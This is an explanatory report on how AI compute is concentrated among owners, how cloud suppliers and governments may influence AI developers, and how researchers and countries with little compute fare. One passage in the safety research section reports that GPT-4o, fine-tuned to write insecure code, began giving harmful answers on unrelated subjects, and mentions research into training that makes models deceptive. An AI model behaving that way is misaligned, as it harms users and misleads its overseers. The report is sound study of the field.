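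Chinese sites are particularly hard to assess. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. But *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site using only Chinese chips and switched part of it on. One gigawatt is more power than CoreWeave's fleet had at the end of 2025. The site would provide much less compute than a gigawatt of Nvidia's latest chips, though, and the report does not establish how many chips are running.

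National totals are also a poor measure of what governments own. Nvidia made about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Governments promote these projects, but Epoch AI finds that companies own most of them.

### A concentration index

Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in per cent, it ranges from almost zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Under American merger guidelines, a market is moderately concentrated from 1,000 to 1,800 and highly concentrated above that.

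For the seven named companies in the table of owners, the calculation is

24.9² + 17.3² + 12.5² + 11.6² + 5.3² + 4.3² + 2.8² ≈ 1,260

This is as concentrated as a market with eight equal owners. It assumes that Chinese companies and "everyone else" consist of many small owners, whose squared shares are negligible. The result changes a lot with different choices:

| What is counted | Treatment of the rest | Index |
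|---|---|---|
| Owners | Many small owners | 1,260 |
| Owners | China as one owner, everyone else as another | 1,550 |
| Owners | Left out, with the seven shares rescaled to 100% | 2,050 |
| Users: five AI developers | Many small users | 330 |
| Users: the same five, with the rest of Google's and Meta's own use added | Many small users | 530 |
| Countries hosting compute | Many small hosts | 5,280 |

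Of the index values for owners, 1,260 is the most accurate. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so no unnamed owner should have more than its 4.3% share. Even if the unnamed owners were all as large as that limit allows, they would add only about 70 points. Leaving them out pushes the index past the "highly concentrated" line even though actual ownership hasn't changed. This is a reason to distrust rankings that show only the biggest companies.

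Use is much less concentrated than ownership because cloud companies rent to many customers. However, nobody has a full list of the remaining users, who account for more than half of the compute. They could add about 200 points if none of them is larger than SpaceXAI.

The figure for countries is so high because the whole United States counts as one holder. That is reasonable for analyzing export controls, since one government can regulate all the companies on its territory, but it would be misleading for analyzing GPU rental prices, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon compete with each other.

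The index for owners is more sensitive to errors in large holdings than in small ones. Google's holdings could be anywhere from 4.25 to 5.85 million H100-equivalents, and that range alone moves the index between about 1,180 and 1,370. Microsoft's share matters almost as much, and the figure for it depends heavily on the analysts' old estimates. Most of the dozens of neoclouds disclose far less than CoreWeave, but their shares are so small that errors in them barely change the index.

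Hidden Chinese holdings would also have little effect on the index. If one company held all 1.6 million H100-equivalents in the highest smuggling estimate, the index would rise by only 64 points, but those chips would more than double China's share of the world's compute. However, Epoch AI may overstate China's holdings, because it assumes Huawei sold every chip it made.

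## Judging whether compute owners steer AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Many people suspect that this lets the owners influence what developers build, when they release it and whom they serve. This is hard to test, because a supplier may have such power without using it, and a developer may avoid decisions its supplier would dislike without being asked.

The contracts between cloud companies and developers usually cover much more than chips. They create several channels through which a supplier could exert influence.

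| Channel | How it could give the supplier influence | What would show it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | The developer may not use, or sell through, other clouds | The developer turns down a better offer |
| Right of first refusal | The supplier can claim new business before its competitors | Competitors stop bidding, or new capacity arrives late |
| Equity | The supplier gets votes, board seats or a right to be consulted | The developer reverses a decision after the supplier objects |
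| Revenue share | The supplier earns money from the developer's sales | The developer changes products or prices to suit the supplier |
| Chip choice | The developer adapts its software to the supplier's own chips | The developer keeps using them when others would be cheaper |
| Access to models | The supplier can use the developer's technology | The supplier launches a competing product based on it |
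| Rationing | The supplier decides who gets scarce capacity | The developer loses capacity after a disagreement while similar customers keep theirs |

A contract can show that a supplier has a power, but showing influence requires evidence that the developer would otherwise have decided differently, and most such evidence is private.

### What the FTC found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to hand over private records and answer questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power, granted by Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to send orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

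By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The developers had promised to spend much of this money on their investors' clouds, an arrangement the FTC calls circular spending. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. One cloud company noted internally that it was risking little, because it could use the capacity itself or resell it if the developer failed.

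At least one contract gave the supplier some control over when and where a developer released its models, though not over what the models could do. The developer had to keep the models on the supplier's cloud at parity with those it sold through its own API, the service that lets other companies' software use a model. It could not release a new model itself before the supplier had it, or offer its direct customers a substantially better one.

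The FTC also found that at least one supplier received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights.

Suppliers also learned a lot about their partners' technology. Some contracts let engineers from one company work inside the other. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until it had a competitive model of its own, and at least one cloud company planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. At least one also wanted to make sure a major developer was not training only on a competitor's chips.

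The documents on rationing mostly concern developers outside the large partnerships. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of GPU time but could not sign long contracts. According to an internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs. Large partners evidently had better access than small developers, but this does not show that suppliers used access to control their partners.

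### What the FTC could not establish

The FTC found that suppliers held many powers over AI developers, but it found much less evidence that they had used them. It noted that suppliers had exercised their consultation and control rights to varying degrees, but did not say what difference this made. It had no documents from other developers or cloud companies, and stated that the partnerships' effect on competition was beyond its scope. Confidentiality rules required it to withhold many details, so readers cannot tell which developer had to follow the parity rule.

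The last part of the study lists possible harms. Suppliers might restrict compute for their partners' rivals, contracts might make it too expensive to switch clouds, and suppliers might use confidential information to compete. Two Republican commissioners supported publication but dissented from this part. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) called it speculation and argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. That criticism of the predictions is fair, but it does not apply to the contract terms, whose publication Ferguson welcomed.

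### Microsoft and OpenAI loosen their tie

Some of the best evidence that a supplier restricted a developer comes from the restrictions that Microsoft later gave up.

| From | Who could supply OpenAI's compute | Which clouds could sell its models |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft | Microsoft's Azure |
| January 2025 | Others, if Microsoft declined the business first | Azure |
| October 2025 | Anyone | Azure for API access, except for US national security customers |
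| April 2026 | Anyone | Any cloud, but new products launch first on Azure |

Microsoft (2025) announced that under the October agreement OpenAI could "now" develop some products jointly with other companies, release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, and provide API access to US national security customers on any cloud. Companies rarely negotiate for permission they already have, so the old contract probably limited what OpenAI released, whom it served and whom it worked with. It is unclear how strict the limit on open-weight models was, because OpenAI had already released one, gpt-oss-120b, that August.

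The old contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) independently, until a new agreement in October 2025 gave it that right. That agreement sets a private compute threshold that limits the size of the systems Microsoft may use if it tries to build AGI with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI has declared AGI. Microsoft kept broad access to that technology, including several years of access to the confidential methods behind models that OpenAI never releases.

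OpenAI paid to loosen restrictions in its contracts with Microsoft. It committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services in the agreement that ended Microsoft's right of first refusal. In April 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a cap (Microsoft, 2026). Before this deal, Microsoft had reportedly considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over a $50 billion cloud agreement (Quartz, 2026). Exclusivity evidently constrained OpenAI, since OpenAI gave up money to end it and Microsoft considered suing to defend it.

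Microsoft, OpenAI's compute supplier, may also have affected who ran the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The offer was credible partly because Microsoft had the chips and the rights to OpenAI's technology. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time. But the employees also had a financial interest in Altman's return and might have forced it without Microsoft.

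Today Microsoft would find it very costly to threaten OpenAI's supply of compute. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that year, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). In the following quarter, OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, or almost 11%, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Microsoft is trying to reduce this dependence by building its own frontier models, according to Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026). If it succeeds, it will have less to lose from a dispute with OpenAI and more reason to favour its own models when capacity is short.

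### Anthropic's suppliers, including a rival

Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in the company, with $20 billion depending on milestones. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to InterCapital. That is about three times everything Amazon has invested or promised, so Amazon's own money could fund at most about a third of it. The commitment averages $10 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic now spends on compute in a quarter, so Anthropic is still free to buy most of its compute elsewhere.

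Anthropic has more reason to worry about switching chips. According to Epoch AI, at the end of 2025 it had Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at one site in Indiana, or about two fifths of its estimated compute. Engineers would need time to move that work to other hardware. But Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so it has more bargaining power than a developer whose software runs on only one kind of chip. It also influences Amazon, having helped design future Trainium chips.

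Anthropic's suppliers get little formal power from owning its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. A company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust will generally choose a majority of the board. Google reportedly holds about 14% of Anthropic, according to The State of AI. Google and Amazon can therefore profit greatly from Anthropic's success without being able to outvote its founders, though they could still influence it by setting conditions on new investment.

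SpaceX is the most surprising supplier, because it also owns the developer of the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic has reportedly committed to renting compute from SpaceX through 2029. At the full price, the rent would have been more than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. The deal is strong evidence against the idea that owners of compute will generally deny it to their rivals, since SpaceX chose to rent to one. But it leaves Anthropic dependent on a competitor for a large part of its capacity.

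Long contracts could give suppliers more leverage in a downturn. Anthropic must keep paying for compute while its own customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If its revenue collapsed, a supplier might accept lower payments in return for exclusivity or access to technology. This does not look imminent, because Anthropic has $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), which would cover more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate.

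### Nvidia's investments in its customers

Nvidia sells chips to many of these suppliers and has invested in several of its customers. Kshirsagar reports that Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave in mid-2025, worth about $3 billion. CoreWeave had bought at least 250,000 Nvidia GPUs and signed contracts worth $22.4 billion to supply OpenAI with compute. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would also invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The money Nvidia invests in its customers could therefore return to it when they buy its chips.

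Kshirsagar put Nvidia's investments and financing commitments at about $110 billion, or 67% of a year's revenue, compared with 24% for Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker that lent heavily to its customers before the crash of 2001. But most of Nvidia's total was the pledge to OpenAI, which never became a firm contract. Nvidia instead agreed in February 2026 to invest $30 billion in OpenAI. It had also promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025 and put another $2 billion into CoreWeave in January 2026. Together these come to up to $42 billion, about 40% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter. Nvidia is still funding its own customers, but the sums are much smaller relative to its business than the original announcement implied.

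The Anthropic deal shows how such money can influence the choice of chips. Anthropic had relied heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips. When Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure compute running on Nvidia hardware. Anthropic was short of compute, so it may have wanted that capacity anyway.

Nvidia's interests differ from those of a cloud company. Google and Amazon design competing chips, so Nvidia benefits if other buyers survive and grow. Its investments probably help spread compute ownership among more companies while keeping them dependent on Nvidia. Deciding which customers get scarce chips first also becomes more sensitive, because Nvidia may own part of one customer but not of its competitor. No public evidence shows that Nvidia has used this power to change a developer's models.

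### What economic theory predicts

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. The reason is that a model costs a great deal to develop and relatively little to run. If development costs F, each unit of output costs c to produce, and a company sells q units, its average cost is

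F / q + c

Suppose developing a model costs $10 billion, serving each unit costs $1 and customers want 10 billion units. One company could supply them at an average cost of $2 per unit. If four companies each developed a model and served a quarter of the market, their average cost would be $5. Scarce compute, data and talent add to the leader's advantage. Vipra and Korinek expect strong competition among models behind the frontier.

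They worry that a company with a monopoly at one stage could extend it to another. A cloud company that owns part of a developer, for example, might refuse to supply that developer's rivals. Suppose it owns a share s of the developer, the refusal costs it m in lost profit, and the developer gains G in value. Refusing then pays if

s × G > m

If a compute owner with a 14% stake in a developer loses $300 million of profit by refusing to supply a rival, the developer would have to gain more than $2.1 billion for the owner to come out ahead. During a shortage, the owner loses almost no profit by refusing, because another customer will take the chips. The incentive to refuse is therefore strongest when the rival has the fewest alternatives. Google should have the strongest incentive of any compute owner, because it owns all of Google DeepMind.

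Google and Amazon nevertheless both supply OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta also rents from Google. So far, the prediction that cloud companies would turn developers away has failed at the frontier. A cloud company that refused OpenAI would lose one of the world's largest customers to a competitor and might draw antitrust scrutiny. The frontier has not become a monopoly either. In a later paper, Korinek and Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers, but still expect economies of scale to favour concentration.

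Kshirsagar sees the market as a contest between a few "incumbent coalitions", each made up of a cloud company and its partner developer. He notes that Mistral and Cohere, two smaller developers, ended up working with Microsoft and Oracle. His account fitted 2025 better than it fits 2026, since OpenAI now buys from Amazon and Anthropic from Microsoft. But his point about small developers is still relevant, because competition between cloud companies protects customers that can commit to spending billions of dollars and does much less for a startup that needs a few hundred chips for a month.

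Developers can also limit a large cloud provider's influence by renting from neoclouds, which have less reason to interfere because most of them do not develop frontier models. But neoclouds can themselves depend on large technology companies. CoreWeave got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft and relies on Nvidia for its chips.

### When a government puts pressure on suppliers

A government could also pressure a developer through its suppliers. The clearest test was a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it permit all lawful uses and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it.

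Anthropic refused. On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the military. Taken literally, the announcement would have forced each to choose between the Defense Department and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost most of its compute.

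That did not happen. The formal designation in March was much narrower, and Anthropic argued that it covered only the use of Claude in work for the department. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to their other customers, and Microsoft supported Anthropic in court. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In April, while it considered the case, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Amazon agreed to its new investment in Anthropic that month.

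The government threatened Anthropic through its suppliers but did not cut off its compute. Anthropic was in a strong position to resist because those suppliers had invested billions in it and expected to earn far more. A smaller developer's cloud company might give in after a phone call. By June, the government's power over Anthropic had become a concern for the company's planned stock market listing, as Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*.

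### Competition remedies

American authorities came closest to breaking up one of these partnerships in November 2024, when the Justice Department, in its internet search case against Google, proposed forcing the company to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that this would make it harder to raise money, and the department dropped the proposal in March 2025. After the FTC study, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected the new administration to scrutinise the AI sector more closely. By early 2026 the FTC was questioning Microsoft's competitors about its cloud, software and AI businesses, but had brought no case against any of the three partnerships.

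In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. It took into account that OpenAI had recently become less reliant on Microsoft for compute. The authority had already closed its reviews of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In July 2025 a separate investigation found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the British cloud market and that few customers switched providers. In March 2026 the authority announced that both companies would take steps to make switching easier, and that it would investigate Microsoft's business software.

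The European Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, so it could not review the partnership as a merger. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to apply the strict rules of the EU's Digital Markets Act to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, aiming to finish within a year. From January 2027 another EU law, the Data Act, will ban cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers, including for moving their data out.

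These measures would mostly help ordinary cloud customers. A frontier developer that spends billions on chips can afford to move its data, and may already use several clouds. Kshirsagar recommends common technical standards and, for projects that receive government support, disclosure of the partnerships' financial arrangements. Neither would determine who gets chips during a shortage. Vipra and Korinek's proposal to limit vertical integration would address that more directly, because a cloud company with no stake in a developer has less reason to favour it. But if such a rule had applied from the start, it might have blocked the investments that paid for much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's early compute.

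## Judging whether researchers and countries with little compute lose influence

OpenAI and Anthropic can resist pressure from their suppliers partly because they are customers who spend billions of dollars. University researchers and most governments have no such bargaining power. If important AI work requires a lot of compute, these researchers and governments are probably losing influence over the technology. There is better evidence about researchers than about governments, because published papers show who did what.

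### Who publishes AI research and who builds large models

In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won an image-recognition contest, and deep learning, the method behind it, soon dominated AI. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used this unexpected shift to study who gained from it. They collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at ten AI conferences and 47 other computer science conferences. They then compared the number of AI papers each group of institutions published with the number they estimated it would have published without the deep learning boom, based on trends at the other conferences.

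| Institutions | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

Ahmed and Wahed found no such gain for companies when they ran the same test on software engineering conferences, or when they used 2009 as a false start date for the deep learning boom. Deep learning is therefore a likely cause of the companies' gain in AI papers. Most of the extra company papers were written with universities, mainly those in the top 50. The universities that lost ground were the lower-ranked ones.

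Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked at what researchers study. They sorted AI papers from a large online archive into several hundred topics and measured how diverse the mix was. One of their measures adds up, over all pairs of topics i and j,

p_i × p_j × d_ij

where p is a topic's share of the research and d is the distance between the two topics, which is larger if they rarely appear in the same paper. For two topics at a distance of 1, an even split scores 0.25 and a 90–10 split scores 0.09.

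The diversity of topics in AI research rose until the mid-2010s, then levelled off or fell on most measures. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics, with more on advertising, recommendation systems and computing hardware, and less on health and the ethics of AI. It also received about twice as many citations per paper. But MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the institutions with the narrowest research, alongside Google and Microsoft, so the difference is not simply between companies and universities.

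Industry accounts for a much larger share of the largest AI models than of research papers. According to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, while industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, the share built by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s.

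The trend has continued. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from academia.

### How many chips academics have

Most academics work with a handful of chips. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 229 language-technology researchers in universities and companies reported how many GPUs they could use, and 62% had fewer than eight. The 15 who had more than 100 each accounted for 86% of all the GPUs reported.

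Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud compute. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a turn. Australian research institutions had an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

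Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long training takes on such hardware. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. With efficient settings, four A100s could train it in 18 days, and a version about seven times larger would take 170 days on the same four GPUs. Training Pythia-1B needed roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/250,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

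### Whether more chips bring more influence

Researchers can influence the field with ideas as well as by building the largest models, and recent studies suggest that developing an influential idea takes much less compute.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,921 papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, the researchers multiplied the number of GPUs in its largest setup by the speed of each GPU. The median in 2025 was 1,248 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, equal to four A100s or about 1.3 H100s.

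From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU power accounted for 84–90% of the total but only 27–32% of citations and 20–33% of awards. After adjusting for topic, year and other factors, ten times as much GPU power was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentile points higher.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Academics led more than three times as many of these papers as industry researchers. At one conference that publishes its rejections, accepted papers used more compute on average than rejected ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

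Both studies rely on what researchers chose to report. Only 38.5% of the papers in Chen and colleagues' sample gave both the type and number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 authors and could compare 140 papers with their authors' accounts. In 46% of cases, the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, sometimes for experiments they left out.

More seriously, these studies count only finished papers. They miss experiments that researchers could not run for lack of chips, and much of the work at frontier developers, who publish little about their best models. The weak link between chips and citations therefore shows that academics can still do respected work with few chips, but not that they could have answered the same questions as a frontier laboratory.

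Companies also shape academic research through the models they release. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT, a language model Google published in 2018, more than tripled at one major conference between 2019 and 2021. Meta's Llama models later became the most widely used in the papers that Hao and colleagues examined. Free models let academics do research they could not otherwise afford, but companies decide which models to release. Company funding may have a separate effect. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers with such funding were more insular as well as more cited.

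### Whether compute caused the shift

The studies establish that industry took over large-scale work, but they provide much weaker evidence on whether a lack of compute pushed academics out. Ahmed and Wahed's method isolates the effect of deep learning's arrival, which increased the value of large private datasets and scarce expertise as well as compute. They also tested compute directly, but used a single figure for each year, based on the best-known models of the time. Anything else that grew steadily after 2012, such as salaries for AI researchers, would have produced much the same result.

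Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, according to Brookings. Some of them probably left academia to get access to chips, so the effects of pay and compute are hard to separate even in principle. Besiroglu and colleagues add that universities rarely employ the engineers needed to run large clusters, and that academics often prefer questions that do not require huge models.

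CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, asked more than 400 AI researchers what limited their work. They named talent as an important factor more often than compute, and academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. The main exception was researchers who already used a lot of compute and wanted more. This is good evidence that a shortage of chips did not hold back most AI research at the time. However, CSET ran its *Compute Survey 2022* in June and July of that year, before ChatGPT made large language models the centre of the field. Researchers also tend to choose projects that fit their equipment, so they may not feel short of it. In a later survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, most academics wanted to run more expensive experiments.

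Research funding overall has also become more concentrated. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at US computing departments in the 90th percentile of funding rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a year, while spending near the bottom barely changed. A department that falls behind in grants loses staff and students as well as chips. Most plausibly, compute is necessary for training large models, and a lack of it is one of several reasons universities stopped training them.

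### Safety research

There is little direct evidence on how a shortage of compute affects AI safety research. The closest comes from Hao and colleagues, who have a category for security papers, which includes work on attacking models and making them more robust. Papers in this category used fewer GPUs than others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Much safety research involves studying finished models, which takes far less compute than training them. Over half of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey used their GPUs to analyse models, while only 17% trained even small ones from scratch. A small team can make an important discovery this way. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI followed up with its own study within months.

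That discovery depended on OpenAI selling access to fine-tuning. Outsiders cannot look inside the leading closed models, however many chips they have, because the developers keep the weights private. Lack of access to models therefore probably limits outside safety research more than lack of chips does. The main exception is research that requires training many large models under different conditions, for example to find out which training methods make them deceptive. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend both public compute that gives priority to safety and interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and supervised access to companies' models.

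### Which countries host AI data centres

Countries can also depend on others for AI compute at several levels. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Bo Wu at the University of Oxford mapped where cloud companies offer AI chips, which country each company comes from and who supplied the chips. They used public listings from the end of 2024 for nine providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe.

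Researchers found AI data centres in only 32 countries, with almost none in Africa or South America. Of 132 sites, American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Most of the chips came from Nvidia. Even a country with AI data centres may therefore have a foreign company running them on chips from a third country.

The map counts sites, not chips, so a small site in one country counts as much as a huge one in Texas. It also leaves out private clusters, government supercomputers and other cloud companies, so more than 32 countries have some AI compute. But universities and startups without their own machines usually have to rent from a large cloud company, and the map is a reasonable guide for them.

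### The June 2026 directive

A country can also lose access to AI without losing any chips. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

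The reported reason was the models' ability to hack. Anthropic had announced that a preview of its most advanced model could independently find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Before the end of June, Commerce authorised the release of the models to specific trusted partners, according to a legal update that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

The directive controlled models rather than chips. A chip embargo leaves installed chips running, but these customers lost the service within days. A national data centre would not have protected them, because Anthropic does not give customers its weights. They could only replace the model with another one. The directive named only Anthropic, so they could switch to OpenAI or Google, but Commerce could issue the same order to those companies.

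This was only one incident, and it affected so many users partly because of how Anthropic identified them. A company that can tell American users from foreign ones could comply with a similar order without cutting off Americans. Such orders would then do less harm to the United States, which would make them easier to repeat. The exemption for trusted partners suggests that Washington would spare some customers, but it would choose which ones.

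Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, so losing it suddenly would be a security problem. They also point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as missing updates and default passwords. For now, fixing those failings would probably improve a country's security more than buying a compute cluster.

### Public computing programmes

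Governments have responded by providing compute themselves. The table compares some of their programmes with Stargate Abilene, the Texas site where OpenAI rents about 510,000 H100-equivalents.

| Programme | Chips | Size relative to Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, first six systems | About 5,000 H100-equivalents | 1% |
| UK AI Research Resource, Isambard-AI supercomputer | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | 1% |
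| Swiss AI Initiative | About 10,000 H100s | 2% |
| India's subsidised pool | Over 38,000 GPUs of various types | About 7%, if they match the H100 on average |
| One planned EU "AI gigafactory" | About 100,000 | 20–45%, depending on the chip |

The NAIRR figure is CSET's estimate of the systems' full capacity, only part of which went to the pilot. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. If they had shared the full capacity equally, each would have had between five and six H100s. That would be a real improvement for a researcher with four older GPUs, but not enough to train a frontier model.

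Planners once proposed much more funding for the full National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), $2.6 billion over six years, according to Brookings. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run the permanent version.

Public compute does not automatically reach the researchers who have the least. Allen and Taufer found that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up 71% of users of national computing resources and used about three quarters of the computing time. Applying takes time and technical help, and richer universities have more of both. Demand can also far exceed supply. According to Brookings, Canada's national platform has been able to meet only about 20% of academic demand for GPUs in recent years.

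Most programmes report how many people they serve, which is weak evidence of whether the research got better. Many turn applicants away, so evaluators could compare the later work of those who just qualified and those who just missed out. No such comparison appears to exist for NAIRR or its counterparts abroad.

The clearest product of public compute is probably Apertus, an open model that Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion word fragments. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took

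6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

which is more than Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released two months later. Moonshot's model was nevertheless far more capable. The Swiss team had other aims, including using only openly available data and supporting over 1,000 languages, so this was not a fair race. Still, it shows that a public institution can obtain enough compute for a large training run and remain well behind in capability, because methods, data and staff also matter.

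### Sovereign AI and its limits

"Sovereign AI" usually means that a country controls the AI systems it depends on, but governments use the term for very different goals. Nearly all governments are unable to train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a country that took three years to reach the level of today's leaders would still be far behind.

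A country can expand its compute and still lose share if the world total grows faster. In January 2025 the British government promised to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year over those five years, it would be about 119 times as large by 2030, and the British programme's share would fall to about a sixth of what it was.

Pooling compute helps up to a point. The EU has planned up to five gigafactories, with about 500,000 chips in total. If these were all B300s, they would provide about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, or 2% of the likely world total at the end of 2026. Leicht reached a similar figure for the gigafactories and French plans combined, assuming they would open in early 2027. Each year of delay would cut the share by more than half. Partners in a regional project also have to agree on where to build it and who gets to use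 it.

Running models domestically is more realistic. Leicht thinks this makes most sense for confidential data, for services such as power grids that must not be interrupted, and for machines that need an answer in milliseconds. Supplying a whole economy is harder because electricity and construction cost more in many of these countries than in the Gulf or the United States. Governments would therefore have to subsidise domestic services or require companies to use them.

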